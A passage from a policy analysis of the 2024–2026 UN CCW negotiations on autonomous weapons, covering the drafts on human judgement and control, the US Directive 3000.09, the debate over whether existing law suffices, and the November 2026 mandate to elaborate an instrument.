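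The GGE's August 2024 draft might have covered software whose recommendations officers have to judge. Sari records that it included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the chair's November version dropped the phrase. The December 2025 text asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but this request covers only autonomous weapons, not such software.

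CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring targeting software under the rules, but it could also bring in maps, radios and intelligence databases. A narrower remedy would apply the rules on profiles to any software that marks people or objects for attack, whoever makes the final decision.

### The standard of human judgement and control

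The December text calls for states to provide "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons through a responsible chain of command, human assessment of the legal obligations, limits on the operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The draft report of July 2026, which followed the June text, kept a requirement of human judgement and control with specific measures, and the ICRC urged states not to weaken that requirement. But the draft dropped an earlier restriction on the types of target, which the ICRC understood as allowing only objects that are military by nature.

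The term "context-appropriate" allows the standard to differ between a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town, but it doesn't specify how much control either needs. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the group that the references to judgement and control create no legal standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon.

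The text became weaker at the group's last session, which ended on 4 September. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported doubts that day about whether states would agree on anything. According to a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats then met behind closed doors and pushed through the removal of requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Tan (2026) summarised the investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

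A serious argument against the review requirement is that it could have worked as a ban, since a weapon would hardly be autonomous if a person had to review each target before every strike. Removing predictability and reliability is harder to justify, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful.

States adopted the weakened report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described it as an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

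### US policy under Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for not explaining what level is appropriate.

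The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator is supervising it and can stop it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). It instead classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The exclusion in the June text closely resembles that category.

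The directive regulates weapons mainly through testing and approval. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Some supervised systems that defend against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt, but systems that target people are not, according to Breaking Defense. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

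On 5 June 2026, the date of the Geneva text, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That aim does not address whether the criteria users set for the weapons pick out lawful targets.

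The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the government had not published a new version by late that month, according to Tan. The 2023 directive contains several safeguards similar to those that American diplomats helped remove in Geneva. The United States may object less to the safeguards than to an international commitment to keep them. A government can revise its own directive at any time, as successive presidents have done with the rules on drone strikes.

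Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Clearer definitions would help officials decide which weapons need review, but they would not settle which target profiles are acceptable.

### Whether existing law is enough

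Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions, whatever weapon a military uses. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat those duties or ban weapons that militaries could use without breaching them.

This is a good argument against a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets. The Phalanx has defended ships against missiles since 1980, and a broad ban could prohibit it without protecting any civilians. The argument is much weaker against the ICRC's proposals, which would still allow states to use the Phalanx against missiles and the Harpy against radars. The ICRC describes its proposed limits as additions to existing law, so their absence from current law is not an argument against them.

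Existing law also leaves major questions open. The ICRC and Sari disagree about when an operator must verify a target, and states do not agree on how much doubt forbids an attack. A treaty could settle some of these questions by limiting the types of target or requiring a person to approve each strike. A treaty that required only "context-appropriate" judgement would not resolve these disagreements.

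### The outcome of 21 November 2026

The CCW's review conference in November was due to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. In September 2025, 42 countries said the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

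Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the United States voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. Russia argued in Geneva that existing law already governed autonomous weapons and objected to the procedure.

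The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By early Saturday morning, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By about 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

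The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has drafted it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

Løvold supports a treaty and blames both powers, though his account of the last night is mostly about Russia. He is right that the mandate gives each of them a veto over any binding rules. The mandate also doesn't commit the group to any of the limits above or require it to address software that only proposes targets.

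Løvold concludes that states wanting stronger rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines after the CCW's members had settled for restrictions. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might also have to begin without them.
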